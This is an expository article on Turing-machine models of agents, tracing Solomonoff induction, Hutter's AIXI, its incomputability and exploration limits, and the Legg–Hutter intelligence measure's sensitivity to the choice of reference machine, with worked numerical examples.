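# Turing-machine idealisations as a baseline for general agent architectures

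## How did the Turing machine become a model of an agent?

A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. The British mathematician Alan Turing devised it in 1936 to settle a question in logic, and theorists still use it to define what a mechanical procedure can and cannot compute. From about 2000, researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI systems that can handle many kinds of task rather than one) began to describe an artificial agent and its environment as Turing machines. They defined the best possible agent in those terms, then compared real designs with that ideal. The best-known ideal is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter developed at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. Other researchers have defined ideals based on different assumptions, and the field has never settled on one.

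A Turing machine in its original form works alone on whatever is on its tape, whereas an agent constantly receives new information, much of it in response to what it has just done, and may have no final answer to produce. Researchers took more than sixty years to get from the Turing machine to a model of an agent, by way of two other problems, search and prediction.

### The machine itself

The tape is a row of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A head sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. For each pair of state and symbol, its rules specify what to write on the square, which way to move the head and which state to enter next.

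For example, a very small Turing machine can add one to a binary number. It has a single working state, "carry", and starts with the head on the rightmost digit.

| Symbol under the head | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | move one square left and stay in "carry" |
| 0 | 1 | stop |
| blank | 1 | stop |

The tape starts with 1011, which is eleven in binary. The head reads the last 1, writes 0 and moves left, so the tape holds 1010. It does the same with the next 1, which gives 1000. Then it reads a 0, writes 1 and stops, leaving 1100, which is twelve.

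In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) described the computable numbers as those whose decimals a person or machine can calculate "by finite means". The Entscheidungsproblem is the question of whether a mechanical method exists that decides, for any logical formula, whether it can be proved. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing argued that his formalism covers anything a human can do by following a definite method. Later literature calls something computable if some Turing machine works it out and always finishes.

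The three rules above can be written as a short text and stored on a tape. Turing used this to design a universal machine, a single Turing machine that reads a description of any other Turing machine, followed by that machine's input, and reproduces its behaviour step by step. Below, a "program" means the text written on a universal machine's input tape, and its length is measured in bits.

The same paper also set a limit on what these machines can do. Suppose the last rule in the table is changed so that, on a blank, the machine leaves the square blank, moves left and stays in "carry". The result for 1011 is unchanged, but on 111 the head turns three 1s into 0s, reaches the blank part of the tape and runs left for ever. For a machine this small, it is easy to see which inputs make it run for ever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that can do this for every machine and every input,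 and no such procedure exists. Suppose a machine H could always determine correctly whether a given machine halts on a given input. It would then be possible to build a machine D that takes a machine's description and uses H to check whether that machine halts when its input is its own description. D then does the opposite: it loops if H's result is "halts" and stops if the result is "runs for ever". Given its own description, D would halt exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. (Turing's own argument concerned machines that go on printing digits for ever; the version about stopping is the textbook form.) Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but no amount of waiting can confirm in general that a program never will.

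### From searching to predicting

Turing had turned to thinking machines by 1950, when "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" proposed judging a machine by its side of a conversation. John McCarthy, the American mathematician who later chose the name "artificial intelligence", took a more formal approach. His 1956 paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* called a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms a correct solution in a finite number of steps. Any such test is a Turing machine. Solving a well-defined problem therefore means inverting a Turing machine, that is, finding an input that makes machine number m produce a desired output r.

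A simple general solver for such problems tries all the inputs in order. Machine m would run forever on some of them, so the solver gives each input a limited number of steps and repeats the search with larger limits. It eventually finds a solution if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever. McCarthy compared the method to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays.

McCarthy also saw why it would be hard to say which of two general solvers is better. No solver is fastest on every problem, because a trivial machine that always guesses the same number beats every other solver on the problems where that number is right. He found that comparing solvers by a weighted sum of their running times worked badly, since the running times outgrow every computable bound. Hutter and his colleagues met the same question when they tried to rank agents.

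In his 1982 *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, McCarthy recalled that he wrote the paper in the summer of 1952 and that the approach did not seem promising even then. He said that he and his colleagues Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon were thinking about machines and hardly at all about programmable computers. As far as he knew, only Turing then saw programming a computer as the way to artificial intelligence.

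The next advance came from a problem whose answer no test can confirm. At the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, the meeting that gave AI its name, Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training, asked McCarthy how to predict the continuation of a sequence from its beginning. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), McCarthy asked in reply whether you would accept a machine's continuation as a reasonable extrapolation if you had seen the machine produce the opening of the sequence and then carry on past it. The discussion stalled there. But Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, credits McCarthy with influencing her husband's ideas on probability. It is easy to see how, since McCarthy's reply makes every machine that reproduces the data a candidate explanation of it. Infinitely many machines will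 fit, however, and the reply gives no way to choose among them.

Solomonoff's answer was to prefer short programs, an approach he set out in a technical report in 1960 and then in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). The underlying quantity is now called Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached it independently a few years later. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine output x. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program prints it, while a typical record of a million coin tosses has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

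Two properties of K(x) matter throughout this literature. First, changing the universal machine changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, because any universal machine can imitate any other if a fixed piece of translating code is put in front of the program, and the difference is at most the length of that code. Second, no program computes K(x) in general. Running more programs for longer can turn up shorter ones that print x, which lowers the estimate towards the true value. But there is no general way to be sure the estimate has reached it, because some shorter program may still be running, and the halting problem rules out a general test for whether that program will ever stop.

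### Why a program of length n weighs 2^-n

Many rules would favour short programs. The weight 2^-n comes from a thought experiment in which a universal machine reads its program from tosses of a fair coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. Each toss has a 1/2 chance of matching the corresponding bit of a particular program, so the chance that the first n tosses spell out a particular n-bit program is 2^-n. All programs of the same length get the same weight, and each extra bit halves it.

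Solomonoff ran into a problem early. There are 2^n strings of length n, so if each has weight 2^-n, every length contributes a total of 1 and the sum over all lengths is infinite. According to Gács and Vitányi, Solomonoff's 1960 report avoided this with an ad hoc correction factor. The cleaner solution is to use a set of programs in which no program is the beginning of another. A run of coin tosses can then match at most one program, so the weights are the probabilities of mutually exclusive events and add up to at most 1.

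The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the coin-fed machine produces output beginning with x. Written out:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The probability that x continues with y is M(xy)/M(x). Shorter programs count for more in this prediction, but longer ones still affect it. Suppose that only three programs reproduce the data so far. One is 5 bits long and continues with a 0, and the other two are 7 bits long and continue with a 1. A program of n bits has weight 2^-n, so the total weight is 1/32 for a 0 and 2/128, or 1/64, for a 1. The next symbol is therefore a 0 with probability 2/3.

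The 1964 paper offered few rigorous results, according to its own abstract. The theorem that justifies the method came in 1978. Suppose the data come from a computable probability distribution μ that the predictor does not know. Then the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, averaged over what μ might produce and summed over all time steps, is at most a constant multiple of K(μ) plus a fixed amount. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. The proof relies on μ being one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with a weight of about 2^-K(μ). M therefore gives every sequence at least about that fraction of the probability that μ gives it, which limits the total error. Gács and Vitányi illustrate the result with a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. The predictions of Solomonoff's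 formula approach certainty for the digits of π and a probability of one half for the random digits.

The bound holds only if some program can compute μ. The predictor itself is not computable, for much the same reason that K(x) is not. Gács and Vitányi agree with the criticism that the formula belongs to a different category from the sources it predicts, but they recommend it as an ideal that can guide practical methods.

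### Two machines that take turns

A predictor observes but does not act, so to model an agent, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, connected two Turing machines. One machine, p, is the agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action from its history so far. The other, q, is the environment. They communicate through two shared tapes. p writes its actions on one for q to read, and q writes its responses on the other for p to read. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other cannot read or change.

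In cycle k, the agent writes an action y_k, and the environment reads it. The environment then writes x_k, which consists of a numerical reward r_k and an ordinary observation o_k, and the agent reads both before cycle k+1 begins. The heads on the connecting tapes move in only one direction, and a reading head may never overtake the writing head. The environment therefore cannot respond to future actions, and neither machine can revise what it has already written. Hutter calls machines that follow these rules chronological Turing machines. Any pair (p, q) of them produces exactly one history.

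As a toy example, suppose the environment outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action repeats the previous observation. The agent's policy is to write 0 first and then always copy the last observation.

| Cycle | Agent writes | Environment writes: reward, observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 1 |

After two cycles, the record also fits a different environment that shows the same observations but rewards only action 1. The third cycle rules out that environment because action 0 earned a reward. An agent in this framework learns by eliminating environments in this way, across all programs q at once. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, compare the agent to an ideal scientist who guesses at the program inside a black box.

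Without rewards, the set-up is symmetrical, and nothing marks p as the agent. Hutter deliberately breaks the symmetry by adding rewards because, he writes, people will eventually be part of the environment and want to dictate to the machine what is good and what is wrong. The agent's task is then to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. If the designer knows the environment program q, and the actions, observations and lifetime are all finite, this is trivial in principle, because the designer can check every possible behaviour and keep the best. Hutter calls the assumption of a fully known environment unrealistic. For an unknown environment, he borrows from Solomonoff and gives each possible q the weight 2^-length(q), which leads directly to AIXI.

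Hutter's article appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who began compiling it in 2001; it is dated 2007. In his online introduction, also called *Artificial General Intelligence*, the AGI researcher Pei Wang treats the book as the start of AGI as a research field. The book included both mathematical ideals and architectures that people were trying to build, and the two camps meant different things by "general". According to Wang, AIXI is general because it is meant to solve all computable problems, while his own system, NARS, is general because it can try any problem it can represent, with no promise of success.

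### Three jobs for one kind of machine

The Turing machine does three separate jobs in Hutter's construction, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The Turing machine defines the set of possible environments. An environment is included only if some program generates its responses or, where chance is involved, computes their probabilities. This set is broad, since it includes anything that anybody could in principle simulate. But it is still an assumption that the real environment belongs to this set, and Solomonoff's theorem offers no guarantee if it doesn't.

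The model also fixes which agents are possible. The policy p is a Turing machine, so any software that one could write qualifies, along with many programs that no physical computer has the time or memory to run. AIXI does not belong to the class of agents for which it serves as the ideal, because planning with the exact universal prior requires numbers that no Turing machine can compute.

Finally, the Turing machine is used to measure complexity. Someone must choose a universal machine, called the reference machine, on which to count program lengths. It is separate from the agent and the environment, and is used only to determine those lengths. Gács and Vitányi describe the effect of this choice as minor, which is true for a predictor with enough data. But each extra bit of program length halves an environment's prior weight, so a 100-bit difference between two reference machines changes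 that weight by a factor of 2^100, or roughly 10^30. An agent that has seen little of its environment may not have enough evidence to outweigh that difference.

A theorist can change how the machine does one of these jobs without changing the others. For example, one can limit the agent's running time and still allow every computable world. One can also weight a short list of environments equally, so that program length no longer matters, while still modelling agents and worlds as Turing machines. Objections also tend to concern one job at a time. The objection that no real computer has an endless tape applies to agents and doesn't bear on whether the world is computable. If the prior looks arbitrary, that is because of the choice of reference machine, and choosing another leaves the set of worlds unchanged.

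## How is the ideal agent built?

Hutter builds AIXI in three steps, assuming that the designer knows progressively less about the environment. In the first step, the designer knows the exact program that generates the environment. In the second, the designer has only a probability for each candidate program. In the third, the designer knows only that some program generates the environment. The rule for choosing actions hardly changes between steps, which differ mainly in where the probabilities come from.

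### From a known world to an unknown one

The score of a policy p in a known environment q is the sum of the rewards in the history they produce, V(p, q) = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m, where m is the agent's lifetime in cycles. The best policy is the one with the highest score. Hutter illustrates why the score covers the whole lifetime with an agent that plays one game of chess after another, makes one move per cycle and receives a reward of 1 only when it wins. If it maximised only the next reward, it would play very badly, because almost every next reward is 0 whatever it does.

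In the second step, the designer does not know q but does know the probability μ(q) of each candidate. These probabilities can describe real chance, as in blackjack, or the designer's ignorance of a deterministic world, and the mathematics is the same either way. The best policy is now the one with the highest expected score, the sum of μ(q) × V(p, q) over all q. Hutter calls this agent AIμ and admits that it is unremarkable, since it restates standard decision theory.

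To find this policy, one has to respect the order of events. The agent sees the first response before it takes its second action, so its second action can depend on that response but its first cannot. The calculation therefore runs backwards. For every history that could lead up to the last cycle, it picks the action with the highest expected reward in that cycle, and this gives each such history a value. One cycle earlier, each action leads to several of these histories, so the action is worth the reward on the way plus the value of the history that follows, averaged by probability. Repeating this back to the present gives the best action now. Computer scientists call this alternation of maximum and average expectimax:

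value of a history = the maximum, over actions y, of the sum over responses x of P(x) × (the reward in x + the value of the history extended by y and x).

Here P(x) is the probability of response x after that history and action y. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use the same equation, but they apply it to states, such as positions on a board, that the agent visits many times. Hutter replaces the state with the complete history, so his model covers worlds in which something from the distant past can still matter. But no history occurs twice, so the agent cannot learn by counting what followed it before.

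In the third step, the designer no longer has μ, so Hutter replaces it with the universal prior. He chooses this prior because of the convergence theorem for Solomonoff's predictor. If the weighted mixture of all programs comes to predict as well as the true distribution, an agent that plans with the mixture might come to act as well as AIμ.

The full equation takes one line in Hutter (2012), *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It is easier to read in two, with y for actions and x for responses:

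```
y_k = argmax_{y_k} Σ_{x_k} max_{y_(k+1)} Σ_{x_(k+1)} … max_{y_m} Σ_{x_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ

ξ = Σ 2^-length(q), over all programs q with U(q, y_1…y_m) = x_1…x_m
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y_k | the action that the agent takes in the current cycle, k |
| argmax over y_k | the action for which everything to its right comes out highest |
| Σ over x_k | a sum over every response the environment could give, each made up of a reward r_k and an observation o_k |
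| the later max and Σ pairs | the same two operations for each remaining cycle, in the order in which the cycles would happen |
| r_k + … + r_m | the rewards still to come |
| U | the reference machine, which runs q with the agent's actions as input |
| ξ | the total weight of all programs that would give exactly these responses to these actions, including the responses already received |

AIXI learns only through the condition on q in the second line, which eliminates every program that contradicts the responses so far. It also handles chance without a separate mechanism, because a world with a fair coin corresponds to a family of deterministic programs, one for each sequence of tosses, whose combined weights represent the coin's probabilities.

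*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more briefly, as the best policy in a single "mixture environment" ξ, the weighted sum of all the candidate environments. The name AIXI is AIξ with the Greek letter spelled out.

### Two buttons and three programs

Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B, and a lifetime of two cycles. Only three programs could be the environment, although a real reference machine runs infinitely many. Each of the three gives a reward of 1 for one button and 0 for the other.

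| Program | Length | Weight | Starting probability | Button that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 8/13 | always A |
| q2 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/13 | always B |
| q3 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/13 | A in cycle 1, B in every later cycle |

The weights add up to 13/32, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. The division does not change which button has the higher value, because it scales both values by the same factor.

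The expectimax calculation starts with cycle 2. By then the agent will know the reward from its first press and will have used it to rule out at least one program.

| First press and its reward | Chance | Programs left | Best second press | Expected second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 1 | 9/13 | q1 (8/9), q3 (1/9) | A | 8/9 |
| A pays 0 | 4/13 | q2 | B | 1 |
| B pays 1 | 4/13 | q2 | B | 1 |
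| B pays 0 | 9/13 | q1 (8/9), q3 (1/9) | A | 8/9 |

Starting with A is therefore worth 9/13 × (1 + 8/9) + 4/13 × (0 + 1) = 21/13. Starting with B is worth 4/13 × (1 + 1) + 9/13 × (0 + 8/9) = 16/13, so the agent presses A.

Suppose the true environment is q3. The first press gives a reward of 1, which rules out q2 and leaves q1 as the most probable program, so the agent presses A again. It gets 0 and misses one reward because the true program was the less probable one. This result rules out q1, and with a longer lifetime the agent would press B from then on.

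In this example the agent learns the same amount from either button, since if one gives no reward, the other would have. So the gap of 5/13 comes entirely from the first reward. If the agent could distinguish the programs by pressing only one of the buttons, that button's value would also include the later rewards that this knowledge makes possible, and the agent would sometimes give up an immediate reward to learn. But it explores only when, under its prior, it expects exploring to bring more reward overall.

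### How far ahead to plan

Hutter regards the horizon, the number of future cycles that the agent takes into account, as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. A fixed lifetime m is simple, but designers rarely know it in advance, and an unlimited lifetime can lead to absurd behaviour. In one example, a worker may take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work, and gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give holiday on only about two thirds of the days. The longer the lifetime, the longer the best first stretch of work. If the lifetime is unlimited, postponing the holiday is always better than taking it, so the worker never takes it and earns no reward. AIμ knows its environment and has the same problem, so ignorance of the environment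 is not the cause.

Discounting avoids this by giving later rewards less weight. If each cycle of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, the agent looks roughly 100 cycles ahead. Hutter objects that the factor introduces an arbitrary time scale. He considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, noting that people of age k seldom plan for more than the next k years. But he prefers to weight the reward of cycle k by 2^-K(k), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k. The effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function.

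The reward sum is also optional. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces it with a general utility function over histories, so environments need only produce observations. To ensure that a best policy exists, the paper requires the utility function to be continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The utility function of the worker with an endless life fails this condition, because working for a very long time and then resting has high utility, while working forever has none.

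### What the proofs cover

By definition, AIXI has the highest expected reward under the universal prior, but this alone guarantees nothing about its reward in its actual environment. The three programs illustrate the difference, and the table gives the total reward that four policies would collect over two cycles.

| Policy | In q1 | In q2 | In q3 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then the same button if it paid and the other if not | 2 | 1 | 1 | 21/13 |
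| A twice | 2 | 0 | 1 | 17/13 |
| B first, then the same button if it paid and the other if not | 1 | 2 | 0 | 16/13 |
| A, then B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 14/13 |

The first row is the ideal agent's policy. A designer who knew the environment could get 2 in any of the three columns, but the ideal agent gets 2 only in q1.

Its policy is, however, Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pressing A twice fails this test, because the first row matches it in q1 and q3 and beats it in q2. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives the general proof. A policy's expected reward is the positively weighted sum of its rewards in the separate environments. A policy that did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere would therefore have a higher sum, but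 AIXI already has the highest. Hutter also proved a "balanced" version: when another policy does better in some environments, its weighted gains never exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. For example, pressing A and then B gains 1 in q3, with weight 1/13, but loses 1 in q1, with weight 8/13.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones. If two policies ever act differently after the same history, some program reproduces that history and from then on rewards only the first policy, while another program rewards only the second, so neither policy can be at least as good as the other in every environment. Even a policy that always presses A is therefore Pareto optimal. Balanced Pareto optimality does rule out some policies, but which ones depends on the weights,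 and hence on the reference machine.

Hutter showed that no agent, including AIXI, can eventually do as well in every computable environment as an agent that knew the environment from the start. In his example, one first action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and the other leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. Whichever action an uninformed agent takes first, it ends up in hell in one of the two environments.

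Even without such traps, a simple environment does not guarantee fast learning for agents as it does for predictors. Suppose exactly one of about a million passwords, each 20 bits long, earns a reward. Any fixed order of guessing could need about a million attempts, because each failure rules out only one password. A predictor of a fixed sequence with a complexity of 20 bits makes on the order of 20 errors, because each error removes a large share of the remaining weight.

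Positive results exist for narrower classes of environments. Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing if, in every environment of a class, its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible average as the lifetime grows. He proved that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, then so is the best policy for a weighted mixture of that class. This covers repeated games, prediction problems and ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can always get back to any situation, so no mistake is permanent. But the theorem applies to a separate agent for each class, using a mixture of only the environments in that class. AIXI uses a mixture of all computable environments, and Leike and Hutter found that without further assumptions about the reference machine, it is not guaranteed to succeed even in all of these simpler environments.

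The remaining hope was asymptotic optimality, a standard that an agent meets if it eventually acts as well as it still can, whatever its past mistakes. In 2003 Hutter claimed that AIXI would meet it in every problem "of relevance", though he allowed that strange exceptions might exist. According to Leike and Hutter, Laurent Orseau later showed that AIXI does not meet it in all computable environments, because it explores too little. AIXI's predictions converge to the truth for the actions it takes, but may not for the others. If two programs give the same reward for button A and differ only on button B, an agent that keeps pressing A never gets evidence to tell them apart, and may never discover that B is better.

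Adding exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one remedy. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, then acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. This agent is no longer AIXI, because it sometimes chooses actions that don't maximise its own expected reward.

### Why no program can be AIXI

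No program can evaluate the sum over q exactly, because of the halting problem. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this directly for every reference machine.

Suppose that some program P chose AIXI's actions. A computable environment could then contain a copy of P and give a reward of 0 until the agent first deviates from what P would do, then 1 in every later cycle. Because this environment is computable, AIXI assigns it some fixed positive weight w. If AIXI follows P, it never deviates and receives no reward. It learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so the average future reward it expects from continuing to follow P falls towards 0. The environment remains consistent with everything AIXI has seen, so the expected value of deviating stays at least w. Eventually the expected value of following P falls below w, and AIXI must deviate because it maximises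 expected reward. This contradicts the assumption that P chooses its actions.

For any fixed lifetime, some program does contain the right answers. A lifetime of 1,000 cycles, for example, allows only finitely many different policies, and a finite table could list the best one. But no single program can produce the right table for every lifetime.

Incomputability comes in degrees, and Leike and Hutter worked out how incomputable AIXI is. The most important degree in practice is limit computability. A quantity is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer so that the answers approach the correct one, even though nobody can tell how close they are. Leike and Hutter call such a program an anytime algorithm, because one can stop it at any time and take its latest answer. They hold that any ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since a model that isn't "would be useless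 to guide practical research".

AIXI in its standard form cannot be computed even in the limit, for two reasons. One is that it can be impossible to establish that two actions are tied. Suppose that buttons A and B are worth exactly the same. Longer calculations bring both estimates closer to the true value, but A may be slightly ahead at one moment and B at the next, and no finite calculation proves that they are equal. Since either button is an equally good choice, this problem can be avoided by accepting any policy whose value is always within a small margin ε of the best. This gives up little, because the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

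The other reason is Hutter's original definition of value for an endless lifetime. Some environment programs stop responding, which can be read as the end of the world or the death of the agent. Hutter's definition counts only the rewards in futures that go on for ever. Leike and Hutter give an example where one action earns a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another earns a tiny reward and the environment continues for ever without further rewards. The original definition favours the second action. This definition is also hard to compute, because it requires knowing which programs never stop responding. On some reference machines, even the version with a margin of ε is not limit computable. Leike and Hutter therefore count each reward as it arrives, whether or not the environment later ends. With this definition and a margin of ε, AIXI is limit computable on every reference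 machine.

Given any history, a program can approximate AIXI by improving its choice of action until the choice is good enough, but it gives no signal when it has reached that point. Hutter's 2012 overview had described AIXI itself as limit-computable, which the later paper corrects. The main obstacle is that the agent doesn't know its environment. If the designer knows a computable environment that never stops responding, and uses a computable discount, an ordinary program can find a policy within ε of the best and stop.

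Limit computability also sets no limit on how long a computation takes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that brute-force approximations are of more theoretical than practical interest, because steady gains in performance would require very rapidly growing amounts of computation. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that an agent can explore and still be limit-computable. It describes such an agent whose shortfall from the best available reward, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every computable environment.

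### Is computation the only thing missing?

In 2003 Hutter wrote that AIXI may overcome "all (except computational) problems" of earlier reinforcement learning algorithms. By 2012 he was calling it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his) and arguing that it could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent. If he is right, any gap between a real system and the ideal is due to limited time and memory, and the builder's task is to approximate one equation with little computation.

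The results on exploration count against the strongest version of this claim. Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI would stop testing alternatives too early in some computable worlds where agents that explore more would not. The claim also rests on two assumptions that more computing power does not support. The first is that only an agent's actions matter, not how it arrives at them. The second is that the environment can affect the agent only through its input, and never by changing the agent's program.

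## How are agent designs ranked against the ideal?

Hutter's first scale for comparing real designs with AIXI was an order relation. In this ordering, one policy is at least as intelligent as another if, after every possible history, its expected remaining reward under the universal prior is at least as high. AIXI ranks highest because it always takes the action that maximises this expectation.

The relation leaves many pairs of policies unranked. In the last section's example of two buttons and three programs, one policy might press A twice and another might press A and then B. If the first press is rewarded, pressing A again has an expected reward of 8/9 and pressing B only 1/9. If the first press isn't rewarded, A is certain to fail again and B is certain to be rewarded. Each policy has the higher expected reward after one of these histories, so neither ranks above the other.

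Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, replaced the relation with a single number for each agent. They started from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned each part of it into mathematics:

```
Υ(p) = Σ 2^-K(μ) × V(p, μ), over all computable environments μ
```

Here p is the agent's policy, V(p, μ) is the expected total reward of p in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ on the reference machine. The result, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is now usually called the Legg–Hutter measure. The sum includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This keeps Υ finite, and the designer doesn't have to choose a horizon because each environment determines when its rewards arrive.

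Legg and Hutter use the weight 2^-K(μ) so that agents that prefer simple explanations do well on average. Their example is a test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits all four numbers and continues with 58, but most people would call 10 the intelligent answer. The weight depends on an environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. An extremely complex environment is very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

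AIXI maximises Υ, the expected reward under the universal prior. It therefore ranks first by definition, so its rank is not independent evidence that Υ captures intelligence. That evidence has to come from comparing how Υ ranks other agents with the opinions people already have of them.

### Specialists, guessers and learners

Legg and Hutter work through a series of such agents. They argue for each comparison informally because K, and therefore an exact score, cannot be computed.

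An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest regularities. Its score is above zero, since some environments give rewards no matter what the agent does.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very high reward in the chess environment. But the rules of chess take a fairly long program to write down, so that environment has little weight, and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter conclude that its score is very low.

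A simple learner does better than either. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest average for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Almost every environment has some regularity that this agent can pick up.

Two extensions of the simple learner show how memory and planning can raise an agent's score on the measure. Suppose an environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The simple learner cannot exploit this because its table does not record its last action, but an agent that records the last two cycles can. In another environment, a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next cycle gives more than five times the reward of two cycles of rest.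 An agent that considers only the next reward climbs only when it acts at random, whereas one that looks two rewards ahead learns to climb.

Legg and Hutter infer from this that each extension raises the score "in general", because the larger agent can adapt to everything that the smaller one can. That is plausible, but it leaves out that a larger table takes longer to fill, so the larger agent may lose reward early in environments where the smaller one already knows enough. Legg and Hutter leave the human score open. Because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score as well.

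### What three bits can do

The table below shows the scores of three policies on the two-button example, with program lengths as complexities and the average reward over the two cycles as V. The q1, q2 and q3 columns give V in each environment.

| Policy | In q1 | In q2 | In q3 | Score | Score after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.266 | 0.156 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.141 | 0.250 |
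| Start with A, switch if unpaid | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.328 | 0.219 |

With the original lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits, "always A" scores 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 + 1/32 × 1/2, or 0.266. The learner in the last row scores highest, as one would hope. A random agent gets 1/2 in every environment and scores 0.203, which is below "always A" but above the other fixed habit. A specialist can therefore outscore a random agent if the environments it specialises in have enough weight. Deep Blue's low score depends on chess having a long program, which gives it little weight.

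A different reference machine could easily swap the lengths of q1 and q3, so that q1 takes 5 bits and q3 takes 2. The environments and policies would behave as before, but "Always B", which ignores everything the agent sees, would now have the best score in the last column, ahead of the learner.

A smaller change than the exchange can also reverse the ranking. The learner scores 1 more than "always B" in q1, 1/2 less in q2, and the same in q3. So the learner ranks higher only if the weight of q1 is more than half the weight of q2, and "always B" ranks higher as soon as q1's program is more than one bit longer than q2's.

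Exchanging the lengths also changes which agent is ideal, so the ideal agent for one reference machine is mediocre for the other. With the original lengths, the ideal agent was the learner. After the exchange, the best policy is to press A and then B whatever happens, because the most likely environment is now the one in which the rewarded button changes.

### Why the invariance theorem does not settle the order

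The standard answer to worries about the reference machine is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

```
|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c
```

The constant is the length of the longer of the two translators between the machines, so it does not depend on x. A constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, so theorists can speak of "the" complexity of a long string.

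The constant is nearly as harmless for a predictor. Changing the machine adds a fixed amount to the error bound for Solomonoff's method, so over a long enough sequence the extra errors become a negligible share of all predictions.

The Legg–Hutter measure weights each environment by 2^−K, so a difference of c bits in K changes the weight by a factor of up to 2^c. The theorem therefore guarantees only that an agent's two scores differ by at most this factor. In the example, c is 3 and the factor is 8, but the highest of the three original scores is less than two and a half times the lowest, so the guarantee does not determine the agents' order in the second set of scores.

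More data won't necessarily correct the weights either, because an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, and its score includes the early cycles, when it had little to go on besides its prior.

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple machines. They still listed the measure as objective, and in 2012 Hutter described it as "formal, objective and non-anthropocentric".

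### Machines on which AIXI fails

Three years later, Hutter withdrew this claim in a paper with Leike. They looked for the worst effects that the choice of reference machine could have, and found almost no limit to them.

Their main device is a "dogmatic prior". They choose any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and add one more environment with a very large weight to an ordinary universal prior. As long as the agent follows the chosen policy, this environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. From the first deviation on, it always gives a reward of 0. The result is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some positive weight.

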